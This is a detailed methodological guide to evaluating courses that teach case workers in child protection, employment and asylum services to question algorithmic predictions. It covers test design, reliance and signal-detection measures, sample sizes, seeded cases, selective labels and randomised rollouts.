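The share of wrong predictions in the test has to be a compromise. If one prediction in ten is wrong at work, a realistic test of 40 cases would contain only four wrong ones, too few to measure how well a trainee spots them. Making half the predictions wrong would give a better measurement, but trainees might notice and start to doubt every prediction.

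In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was normally right 86 percent of the time. They chose each person's 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on eight. Someone who always followed the advice would therefore have scored 50 percent.

Twelve wrong predictions in 40 seems a reasonable compromise. Trainees will probably still catch a larger share of them than they would at work, because wrong predictions are rarer there and people tend to miss rare things. The proportion of wrong predictions should stay the same in every test, and the trainer should tell trainees the same thing about it each time.

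### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

For each case, trainees should record a first decision, look at the prediction and then record a final decision. Without the first decision, the trainer can't tell whether someone who agreed with a right prediction took good advice or already knew the answer. Schemmer and colleagues use both decisions to define two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases first wrong, then corrected by following right advice}}{\text{all cases first wrong where the advice was right}}$$

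$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases first right, and kept right despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases first right where the advice was wrong}}$$

Suppose a trainee gets 28 right predictions and 12 wrong ones. Her first decision is wrong in 10 of the 28 cases with right predictions, and she corrects it in 4, so her relative AI reliance is 40 percent. Her first decision is right in 8 of the 12 cases with wrong predictions, and she sticks to it in 6, so her relative self-reliance is 75 percent. The other 22 cases don't count toward either measure, because her first decision agreed with the prediction.

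Her results are fairly typical. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice*, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. When the AI contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted its advice in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. If case workers behave similarly, a course that teaches them only to resist predictions will concentrate on what they already do better.

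In 4 of the 22 cases that don't count, the trainee and the prediction were wrong in the same way. According to Raees and Papangelis, the older approach treats following the prediction in such a case as over-reliance, while the approach of Schemmer and colleagues leaves it out. An agency should report these cases separately, because a shared mistake can do just as much harm to a family as any other.

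Some tests ask for a number instead of a yes or no. For these, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a case worker first puts a risk at 10 percent, then sees a prediction of 35 percent and settles on 20, the weight she gave the prediction is her 10-point change divided by the 25-point gap, or 0.4. This doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate, so the trainer should compare the average weight given to right predictions with the average given to wrong ones.

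### Two courses that both produce more queries

The test should also record when trainees query a prediction, whatever they finally decide. The table shows invented results for a typical trainee before training and after one of two courses.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions queried, out of 12 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Right predictions queried, out of 28 | 3 | 18 | 4 |
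| Total queries | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| Share of queries that concerned a wrong prediction | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| d-prime | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.50 |

Course A comes out ahead in the first row, but trainees who took it also queried almost two-thirds of the correct predictions, so they had mainly become more suspicious.

The last row measures how well trainees tell wrong predictions from right ones. The measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory:

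$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of wrong predictions that a trainee queries, and $F$ is the share of right ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. After course B, $H$ is 8/12 and $F$ is 4/28, so d-prime is 0.43 − (−1.07) = 1.50. Someone who queries right and wrong predictions equally often has a d-prime of 0.

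The idea is that every prediction arouses some suspicion, and wrong ones arouse more on average. A trainee queries a prediction when her suspicion passes some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she will query more predictions, both right and wrong, but she won't be any better at telling them apart. Course A lowered the threshold, while course B increased the distance between the average suspicion aroused by right and wrong predictions, which d-prime measures. With the d-prime measured after course B, a trainee could lower her threshold until she caught 9 wrong predictions, the same number as after course A, and would query only about 6 of the 28 right ones.

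The difference would greatly affect workload. If an office received 2,000 reports a year, one prediction in ten was wrong and staff behaved as they did in the test, they would make about 1,300 queries a year after course A and 390 after course B. At half an hour per query, that is about 650 hours compared with 195. Course A would take about 455 more hours and catch about 17 more wrong predictions.

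Real training has had effects like those of course A. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, which seemed to show that the game worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later reanalysis that separated discernment from general suspicion. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general and no better at telling true from false.

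A low d-prime isn't always the trainees' fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, notes that people can miss a sign because the screen is badly designed or they have too little time. Trainees should therefore mark which fact led them to make each query. If hardly anyone marks a missing date of birth, the agency should check where that field appears on the screen before planning another lesson.

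### Why one person's result means little

Twelve wrong predictions are too few to judge an individual trainee. A trainee who catches half of all wrong predictions in the long run has a 19 percent chance of catching 8 or more out of 12, and the same chance of catching 4 or fewer. If a trainee catches 8, the 95 percent confidence interval for her long-run rate is about 35 to 90 percent, and the interval for her d-prime of 1.50 is about 0.6 to 2.4.

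The best figures on how long such a test must be come from airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these pictures, shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years, to find out how many are needed to rank officers reliably. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. It reached 0.7, a common minimum, after 93 to 189 pictures per officer, depending on the period. Where a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 pictures.

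They also confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability changes with the length of a test:

$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of the original test and $r_2$ is the reliability of a test $k$ times as long. If case workers' results resembled the officers', a test with 12 wrong predictions would have a reliability of only 0.13 to 0.23. Casework may be different, but an agency shouldn't pass or fail anyone on this test.

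### Pooling results and choosing a sample size

The group's average is much more informative. If 30 trainees take the test, the agency gets 360 decisions about wrong predictions. These are worth less than 360 independent decisions because each person's decisions tend to resemble one another. If $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the effective number is

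$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each trainee makes 12 decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same trainee is 0.1, the 360 decisions give as much information as about 171 independent ones. If the group catches 67 percent of wrong predictions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

The simplest approach is to calculate d-prime for each person and average the results. The formula gives no finite value for someone who queries all the wrong predictions or none of them. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of predictions each person queried and 1 to the total number of predictions, separately for wrong and right predictions.

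The choice of cases also affects the result. If all 30 trainees get the same 12 faults and two of those faults are obvious, the whole group will look better than it is. The trainer could instead write 80 cases and give each person a different selection. At seven minutes a case, a test of 40 cases takes four hours and 40 minutes. Since the agency is measuring the group, it could reasonably give each person 20 cases and halve the time, though the result would be less precise.

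To compare two groups of trainees, the agency needs roughly this many people in each:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the groups that the agency wants to detect, measured in standard deviations of people's scores. With this many people per group, the agency has an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a medium difference of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group, and detecting a smaller one of 0.3 requires about 175.

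An office with 30 case workers would have only 15 in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a short course. Neighbouring agencies could run the trial together to include more people. Testing everyone before the course also helps, because adjusting for the earlier scores reduces the number of case workers needed by about 36 percent if earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.6.

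Published scores are a poor substitute for a trial. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and many did tasks unrelated to anything they knew about.

### What to compare the course with

The cheapest design tests the same people before and after the course, but its results can easily mislead. In a study of the game *Bad News* with 1,002 people in India, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier.

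Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order, and found no improvement. Even those who saw the original order did not improve, so the order may not fully explain the earlier result. Each test had only two true headlines, which made the results sensitive to the choice of headlines. An agency should write two versions of its test and have half the trainees start with each.

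Even when the agency swaps test versions, people may do better the second time because they have learned how the test works or because the agency has fixed a confusing screen in the meantime. To rule out these explanations, it can randomly assign staff to take the course now or in a few months, and test both groups at the same times. If teammates are likely to discuss the lessons, the agency should assign whole teams. This requires more people than the formula gives, because teammates tend to resemble one another.

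A third design gives the comparison group a different course of equal length. Suppose the average d-prime rises from 0.57 to 1.50 among trainees who take course B, to 1.20 among those who take the comparison course, and to 0.90 among those who only take the tests. Course B then adds 0.60 to the gain from testing alone. Half of that 0.60 comes from things the two courses share, such as time spent on cases and a trainer's attention, and half comes from what only course B teaches.

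The comparison course should resemble the real one as closely as possible. In several studies of *Bad News*, the comparison group played Tetris, which involves no news. Seabrooke and colleagues would prefer a game with the same material but no training in spotting false news. An agency's comparison group could discuss the same files for 12 hours without any lessons on querying predictions. If the agency would otherwise give a standard lecture on AI, it could use that instead, extended to the same length.

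An evaluation could also compare the course with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Berger and colleagues found that, across the ten data sets, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. However, it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, and it required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The person and the AI must also be answering the same question, so the procedure would suit a benefits rule better than a child protection score.

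Whatever the design, the agency should choose its main measure before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to report whichever measure improved. It should also count everyone in the group they started in, including those who dropped out, since people who struggle may be the most likely to leave.

### Later tests, new faults and different clients

A test on the last day of a course shows what trainees can do while the lessons are fresh. In a randomised trial of a five-day game, reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, players became better at recognising misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. An agency should therefore test staff again with new cases after about three months, and the group waiting for the course should not take it until after that test.

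Trainees may also learn to spot only the faults they practised on, as happened in the experiment with the industrial aid. To check for this, the trainer can include some kinds of fault in the test that the course didn't cover. If 8 of the 12 wrong predictions in the test have familiar faults and 4 have new ones, a trainee who catches 8 could have caught 7 familiar and 1 new. That trainee would have learned to spot the faults from the course but might miss new ones the system produces.

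Trainees can also reach the same total by catching different kinds of error, so six of the wrong scores should be too high and six too low. If trainees catch all six low ones but only two of the high ones, they have mostly learned to suspect reassuring scores, and the course will do little for families whose scores are wrongly high. The trainer should also count queries of correct predictions separately for high and low scores.

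To check whether trainees treat client groups differently, the trainer can write two versions of a case that differ only in one detail, such as the family's name or the client's accent. Each trainee sees one version, chosen at random. If trainees query a correct low score more often when the family has a foreign name, the name is affecting their judgment even though it has no bearing on the evidence. Such comparisons need a lot of data. Detecting a difference in how much a course helps two client groups takes roughly four times as many trainees as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A small agency can look for very large gaps, but finding none doesn't show that staff treat everyone alike.

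### Satisfaction, confidence and quizzes

Most agencies end a course with a feedback form, which can show that trainees found the session dull or the room too hot, but not whether their judgement improved. Trainees who took course A might well have enjoyed it and gone back to work feeling much more alert, even if their judgement was no better.

Trainees' confidence is also a poor measure of whether training has worked. *Good News about Bad News* reported that playing the Bad News game made people more confident and more resistant to misinformation. Researchers who reanalysed the same data found that players had become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

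Trust ratings can also stay the same when people's reliance on AI changes. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, some people saw the AI's advice with the most influential words in each review highlighted. Their relative AI reliance was 39 percent, compared with 30 percent for people who saw the advice alone, but both groups gave the AI an average trust rating of about 4.4 out of 7.

A ten-minute knowledge quiz can show whether staff are mistaken about what goes into a score. But people can know a fact and still fail to apply it, like the radiologists who double-counted evidence from X-rays.

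### Seeded cases in live work

Staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. *Blind testing in firearms* raises this problem with forensic laboratories' mandatory tests, which may overstate how accurate analysts are in routine work. One solution is to slip cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. ICO's *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a similar option: "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

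At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software put a fake weapon into 2.9 percent of bags. When an officer pressed the button to report a weapon, the software immediately revealed whether it was fake. If it was, the officer had to examine the bag again without it. Officers who spotted more fakes were also more likely to catch people the airport sent to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

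An agency should expect some of the problems the airport had. Officers found more of the fakes over the years, perhaps because they had improved or had come to recognise the pictures, so an agency should replace its seeded cases regularly. The airport also could not count false alarms properly, so an officer who reported a weapon in every bag would have had a perfect record. To avoid this, an agency should count how often trainees question correct predictions. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who learn there is no fake in a bag may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

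Most agencies can't seed enough cases to assess individuals. If an office seeds 3 percent of 2,000 reports a year and splits them evenly among its 30 case workers, each worker will get two a year. At that rate, it would take more than 46 years to reach the 93 that airport officers needed for a reliability of 0.7. The 60 seeded cases could still be used to estimate the office's overall catch rate, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if staff catch two-thirds of them.

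The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas tests its analysts with entirely fictional cases. In a 2015 statement from the laboratory, Dr Stout said that "the goal with this isn't to trip people up". *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the quality division, which is separate from the analysts, submitted 973 test cases between September 2015 and December 2018. Analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily, and recognised only 51 as tests. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, the laboratory aims to submit test material equal to 5 percent of each section's output in the previous year.

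These programmes largely avoid the risks of casework, because screeners can rescan a bag and a fictional blood sample involves no real patient. But if an agency shows a false low score for a real child, the team may leave that child in danger. Correcting the score a minute later might not be enough, because the first impression could still influence the team. An agency should therefore never falsify a real child's risk score, even briefly.

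Fictional families are safer, but they need safeguards too:

- Someone outside the team keeps a list of the seeded cases and can stop the exercise at any time.
- That person intercepts each case before staff contact a school, the police or another agency.
- Seeded cases stay out of urgent queues, and the agency provides extra staff time so that real clients don't wait longer.
- The agency deletes the cases afterwards, so that they don't enter its statistics or the data for the next model.
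- Staff know that seeded cases exist, and managers don't use a handful of results to discipline anyone.

Generated text is probably the best place to start. Software could insert a false sentence into a copy of a draft note and record whether the case worker removes it before approving the copy. It would then restore the original draft, whether or not she had noticed the false sentence, and have her check that too. Someone should inspect every restored note the same day, because if the software failed to restore even one, an invented statement could remain in a real child's file.

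## Judging the effect on real cases

A case worker who catches most of the wrong predictions in a test may catch fewer at work, where she has less time and nobody has told her to expect errors. She may also change her behavior only while someone is watching, like the bail judges who followed their algorithm more closely before an election and then stopped. An agency therefore has to find out whether its clients are better off after the course, which its own records don't reliably show.

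### Harm that nobody records

The main difficulty is selective labels. What an agency learns about a child depends on what it decided to do.

| | Child is suffering harm | Child is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigates | The investigator will probably find the harm | The investigator finds nothing |
| Team screens out | The file stays empty unless someone reports the child again | The file stays empty |

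Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reported children are suffering harm. Before the course, teams investigate 300 children and find 60 of the 100. After it, they investigate 200 and find 50, so they miss 50 harmed children instead of 40. A manager might still see an improvement, because the share of investigations that find harm has risen from 20 to 25 percent and the records show hardly any of the missed harm.

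Investigated families present a different problem, because the investigation can change the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues point out that it may connect a family with help that prevents abuse. A team that was right to investigate may then seem to have raised a false alarm.

An agency learns little by guessing the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues tried this for bail judges, assuming first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

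### Outcomes from outside the agency

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for harm in records that another organization keeps. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They requested records from all of Colorado because families move, and 14 percent of the hospital visits they matched were outside the county. They left out the first 30 days after each report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor about an old, untreated problem, which could make investigations appear to cause ill health.

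This approach assumes that hospitals are equally likely to record harm to the clients of trained and untrained staff. That would be false if the course led staff to send more children to doctors, or if families avoided hospitals after a visit from staff. Hospitals also miss much neglect, and doctors record far fewer cases of maltreatment than occur. Grimon and Mills therefore combined six kinds of hospital visit. They had chosen the six in advance, but not the method of combining them. An agency should decide both before it sees any data.

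Employment services can use tax records to measure whether a course for case workers helps more people find work. When Sweden's employment service checked its files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes about a job or full-time studies that its register had missed. If a course taught staff to keep better records, the register could show more people finding work even if the actual number hadn't changed. Rambjer used payroll tax data instead.

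### Giving trained and untrained staff comparable cases

If trained workers' clients do better, it may be because their cases were easier. Allocating cases at random solves this problem, and some booking systems already come close to doing so. In Sweden, age, education and disability strongly predicted a jobseeker's score but predicted almost nothing about which kind of case worker the person met. Rambjer left out local offices, which served people who needed a translator or could not register online, because allocation there was not close to random. An agency should also check whether clients' characteristics predict which worker they get, since a supervisor may quietly give the hardest families to whoever has just finished the course.

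Workers who volunteer for a course may already be more careful than their colleagues, so the two groups could handle comparable cases differently even if the training had no effect. The order in which workers are trained should therefore also be random.

The agency can then compare only the children each group screened out. Nobody investigated these children, so if fewer of those screened out by the trained group later suffer harm, the trained staff were probably better at choosing whom not to investigate. Grimon and Mills consider this their best test of whether investigations went to the right children. The test works only if both groups screen out about the same share of children, because when a group investigates more children, those it screens out will usually be at lower risk.

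### Learning from lenient and strict staff

Sometimes an agency wants to know what would have happened if it had simply obeyed the system. It can't observe this directly, but differences between staff can help. Angelova and colleagues developed the method for bail judges, and Rambjer applied it to case workers. In child protection, it might work like this, with invented figures:

1. A team screens out 70 percent of all reports. The analyst finds the cut-off at which the system would do the same, say a score of 14 or below.
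2. Among reports with those scores, strict teams screen out 80 percent and lenient teams 90 percent. Hospital records show later harm to 2.0 percent of the children whom the strict teams screened out and 2.5 percent of those whom the lenient teams did.
3. A straight line through these points reaches 3.0 percent for a team that screens out every such report. This is the estimate for the system alone.
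4. Of all the children whom the team actually screened out, whatever their score, 2.6 percent suffered harm. The team therefore did better than the system by 4 children in every 1,000 it screened out.

Matching the 70 percent matters because a team that investigates more families will miss fewer children even if its judgement is poor. When Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised defendants' rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

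The method requires comparable cases and enough lenient staff that the line doesn't extend far beyond the data. Swedish case workers left between 71 and 97 percent of their clients to search for work alone, so the line extended only a short way past the data. If the most lenient team had left only 75 percent to search alone, even a slight curve in the true relationship could have changed the answer. Both studies checked whether lines of other shapes gave similar results.

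The method also needs a lot of data. The bail study had 37,855 cases and 62 judges, but its estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to use. A state could apply the method to its counties, but an office with 30 case workers could not.

### Introducing the course in stages

The most direct way to measure a course's effect is to choose at random when each team takes it. In a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs Wang and Baiocchi list, teams start the course at different times until all of them have been trained. Each month, the agency compares the trained teams with those still waiting.

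*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI training for 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The researchers gave 1,197 judges a legal chatbot called JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lessons on how to use it and check its answers. Another 180 got the chatbot with a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Comparing the first two groups shows what the tailored lessons added. Judges who took them logged in about 56 times, compared with about 10 times for those given the chatbot and the general course.

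Court results were available only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of trained judges. They estimate that a district where 20 percent of the judges had the chatbot and the tailored lessons resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year than it would have if no judges had them. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. But these results don't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the chatbot, so they can't show whether the lessons improved anyone's decisions.

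A staged rollout assumes that the waiting teams don't pick up the lessons early. Mehmood and colleagues gave each judge a password and monitored the system for shared accounts, but an agency can't control the advice that colleagues give each other informally, so it should randomise whole offices if it can. It should also count each family under the first team that handled its case. Otherwise, families with repeated reports will be more likely to end up in the trained group.

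Serious harm is rare, so these trials have to be large. For a change of $d$ in an outcome that affects a share $p$ of clients, the earlier formula for the size of each group becomes

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the course cut the share of children suffering harm from 5 to 4 percent, the agency would need about 6,900 children in each group to detect the difference. An office with 2,000 reports a year and about two children per report would take more than three years to fill both groups. It would take even longer once the analyst allowed for similarities between siblings and among cases handled by the same team, so most agencies would have to pool their data.

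### What the overrides add

An agency without a lenient team can use a two-by-two grid to get a rough estimate of what overrides add. Suppose staff investigated 300 of 1,000 children, and the system alone would also have chosen 300.

| | System would investigate | System would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | 150 children, 15 later harmed | 150 children, 9 later harmed |
| Staff screened out | 150 children, 12 later harmed | 550 children, 11 later harmed |

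In all, 47 children suffered harm under the staff's decisions. In 26 of these cases the system agreed with the staff, so the decision would have been the same either way, and these cases count toward the total for both. Where the two disagreed, the analyst has to estimate how many children would have suffered harm under the system's decisions.

Grimon and Mills made assumptions that favored the algorithm. They assumed that the children whom only the staff chose to investigate would have been no worse off without a visit. For the children whom only the algorithm would have chosen, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. In this example, if a visit prevented half of the harm, the 12 would become 6, and the system's total would be 26 + 9 + 6 = 41, so the system seems to do better.

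But if visits prevent half of the harm, the 9 children in the top right would have been 18 without visits. The system's total would then be 50, and staff would have done better. The first estimate is therefore a best case for the system. If staff match or beat it, their overrides are probably worth keeping, but the agency learns little if they fall short.

Fortunately, an agency doesn't need this estimate to judge the course. Let $H_S$ be the share of children who would suffer harm if the system decided alone, and $H_T$ and $H_U$ the shares under trained and untrained staff. The value of each group's overrides is the harm they avoid, so the course's effect on that value is

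$$(H_S - H_T) - (H_S - H_U) = H_U - H_T$$

If cases were assigned to the groups at random, the unknown $H_S$ cancels out, and the agency can compare how many children suffered harm in each group's cases and how many families each group investigated. It needs the grid or the lenient teams only to decide whether staff should override the system at all.

Rambjer used another method, comparing the clients of case workers who often override the system with the clients of those who seldom do. This doesn't require reconstructing the system's decisions, but it could mislead if frequent overriders were also better at something else, such as choosing the right programme. Rambjer checked for that and found only a weak link, which could have been chance.

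### When the prediction target is the wrong yardstick

All these comparisons need an outcome that reflects what staff are supposed to achieve. The law allows bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions. The researchers warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may lawfully pursue several aims.

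Most casework is more like sentencing. The law requires some child protection investigations regardless of the predicted risk, which is partly why Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm on its own. An evaluator who compared only removals would count many of these investigations as mistakes, as with the Swedish overrides that applied an eligibility rule.

An agency should write down each lawful aim and choose a separate measure for it. A jobseeker service, for example, might measure total employment after a year and the share of high-risk people who get help. For overrides that apply an eligibility rule, the agency should separately check whether staff applied the rule correctly.

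Even a sensible measure can mislead if it covers only some clients. Some Swedish case workers matched programme places to need less well than the algorithm did, yet employment was higher among the people they sent. They may have sent people who would have found work anyway.

### When nobody knows the right answer

An asylum office may never learn whether it was right to believe someone. It can still judge how staff reached their decisions, which is the idea behind critical use. Suppose the office takes 100 decisions from trained staff and 100 from untrained staff, removes names and dates, and gives them to two experienced reviewers who don't know who took the course. For each decision, the reviewers could answer these questions:

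- Does the written reason cite a specific fact, and does the file support it?
- Was that fact truly absent from what the system used?
- Does it bear on the legal question?
- Did the case worker deal with the strongest fact on the other side?

To answer the second question, the reviewers need the list of the system's inputs. They should review decisions that followed the system as well as overrides. The course teaches people how to write reasons, so better notes alone don't prove better decisions. Checking each cited fact against the file or recording makes it harder to score well on style alone.

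Reviewers will disagree, so the office should report how often. In the Pakistani trial, two lawyers compared pairs of written judgments without knowing which were written after the training. They chose the same one 73 percent of the time. Assuming they would have agreed half the time by chance, kappa is about 0.46, which is only moderate agreement. An office should therefore trust an average over many decisions, but not one reviewer's verdict on one case worker.

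A language model can make such comparisons cheaply. In the same trial, GPT's choice matched the lawyers' combined view 70.6 percent of the time. It rated the later judgment better in about 59 percent of pairs from judges who had the chatbot and tailored lessons, compared with 42 percent in the group without the chatbot. However, the judges with the chatbot had also started to submit more AI-generated text, and GPT may rate text like its own more highly. An office that uses a model this way should have people check a sample of its verdicts.

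Where some outcomes are known, an agency can test statistically whether staff's private evidence helps. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each judge's decisions using only information available to the algorithm. The best judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the other information they used seems to have been useful. Weaker judges did worse than their models, which suggests that their extra information was mostly noise. These weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A child protection agency could look for a similar increase in investigations of low-scoring families after a widely reported death.

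Another measure is how much decisions depend on arbitrary differences between models. Two equally sound models may give the same family a 12 and a 16. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which describes a field experiment in college admissions, calls the effect of these differences on decisions "algorithmic sensitivity". An agency could measure it on closed cases, without knowing which decisions are correct, by showing some staff one score and some the other. But staff who ignore every score would have a sensitivity of zero, so a low figure is good only if staff still respond to real differences in risk.

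Appeals and reversals are the most familiar measures, but they miss some errors. A person refused a benefit may appeal, but one who was wrongly given it won't, and neither will a child whose case a team wrongly screened out. People with a lawyer or a good command of the language probably appeal more. Agencies should count appeals per 1,000 decisions of the same type, since the total can rise just because staff decide more cases. Reversals are better evidence of error but take longer to arrive. Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years before they can use them.

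### Client groups, time and lasting effects

An average improvement can hide harm to some clients. The agency should compare outcomes, investigations and overrides between groups, but results for small groups are uncertain. Only 3.6 percent of the children in Grimon and Mills's trial, about 170, were recorded as Black, and the researchers urge caution about the results for them. When a group is that small, someone should also read the case files.

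Groups may differ in need, so equal rates are not always the right goal. Evaluators learn more by comparing people in similar circumstances and checking whether staff accept the same kind of evidence from each group. An asylum office might find that trained officers check the interpreter's work for speakers of one language but not another.

The agency should also record the time from report to decision, including for cases where nobody questioned the prediction. If the training adds five minutes to every report, an office that handles 2,000 reports a year would spend about 167 more hours on them, and questioning predictions might delay visits to other families. Asking staff how long they spend is easy but unreliable, so timestamps are better if people enter them promptly.

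Effects may also fade, as they did in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. Measuring at three, six and twelve months would show whether they do, but only if some teams are still untrained at twelve months to serve as a comparison group.

### Continuing, revising or stopping

The agency should agree on a table like this one before it sees the results, and add figures for the smallest worthwhile gain and the longest acceptable delay.

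| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clients do better on an outside measure, no group does worse, and delays are acceptable | Continue, and measure again after a year |
| Reasons improve on blind review, but there are too few cases to judge outcomes | Continue for a fixed period and pool data with other agencies |
| Staff reject more wrong predictions but also many more right ones | Revise, with more practice on sound predictions |
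| Gains disappear within a year | Revise, after checking workload and whether managers support queries |
| One client group does worse | Pause the lessons that may be responsible, review that group's cases and revise |
| Staff find real faults, but nobody repairs them | Repair or suspend the system before spending more on training |
| A large trial finds no worthwhile gain in outcomes or reasoning | Stop |
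| Clients do worse overall, or delays put people in danger | Stop at once |

No published study appears to have measured how a government course in questioning predictions affects real cases. The Pakistani trial comes closest, but it taught judges to use and check a chatbot, and its court results don't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the tool. Grimon and Mills measured what happened to real children, but their study randomized which families' scores staff could see, not which staff got training. An agency that introduced its course in random order and followed its clients for a year would probably be the first to measure the effect of such training on real cases.
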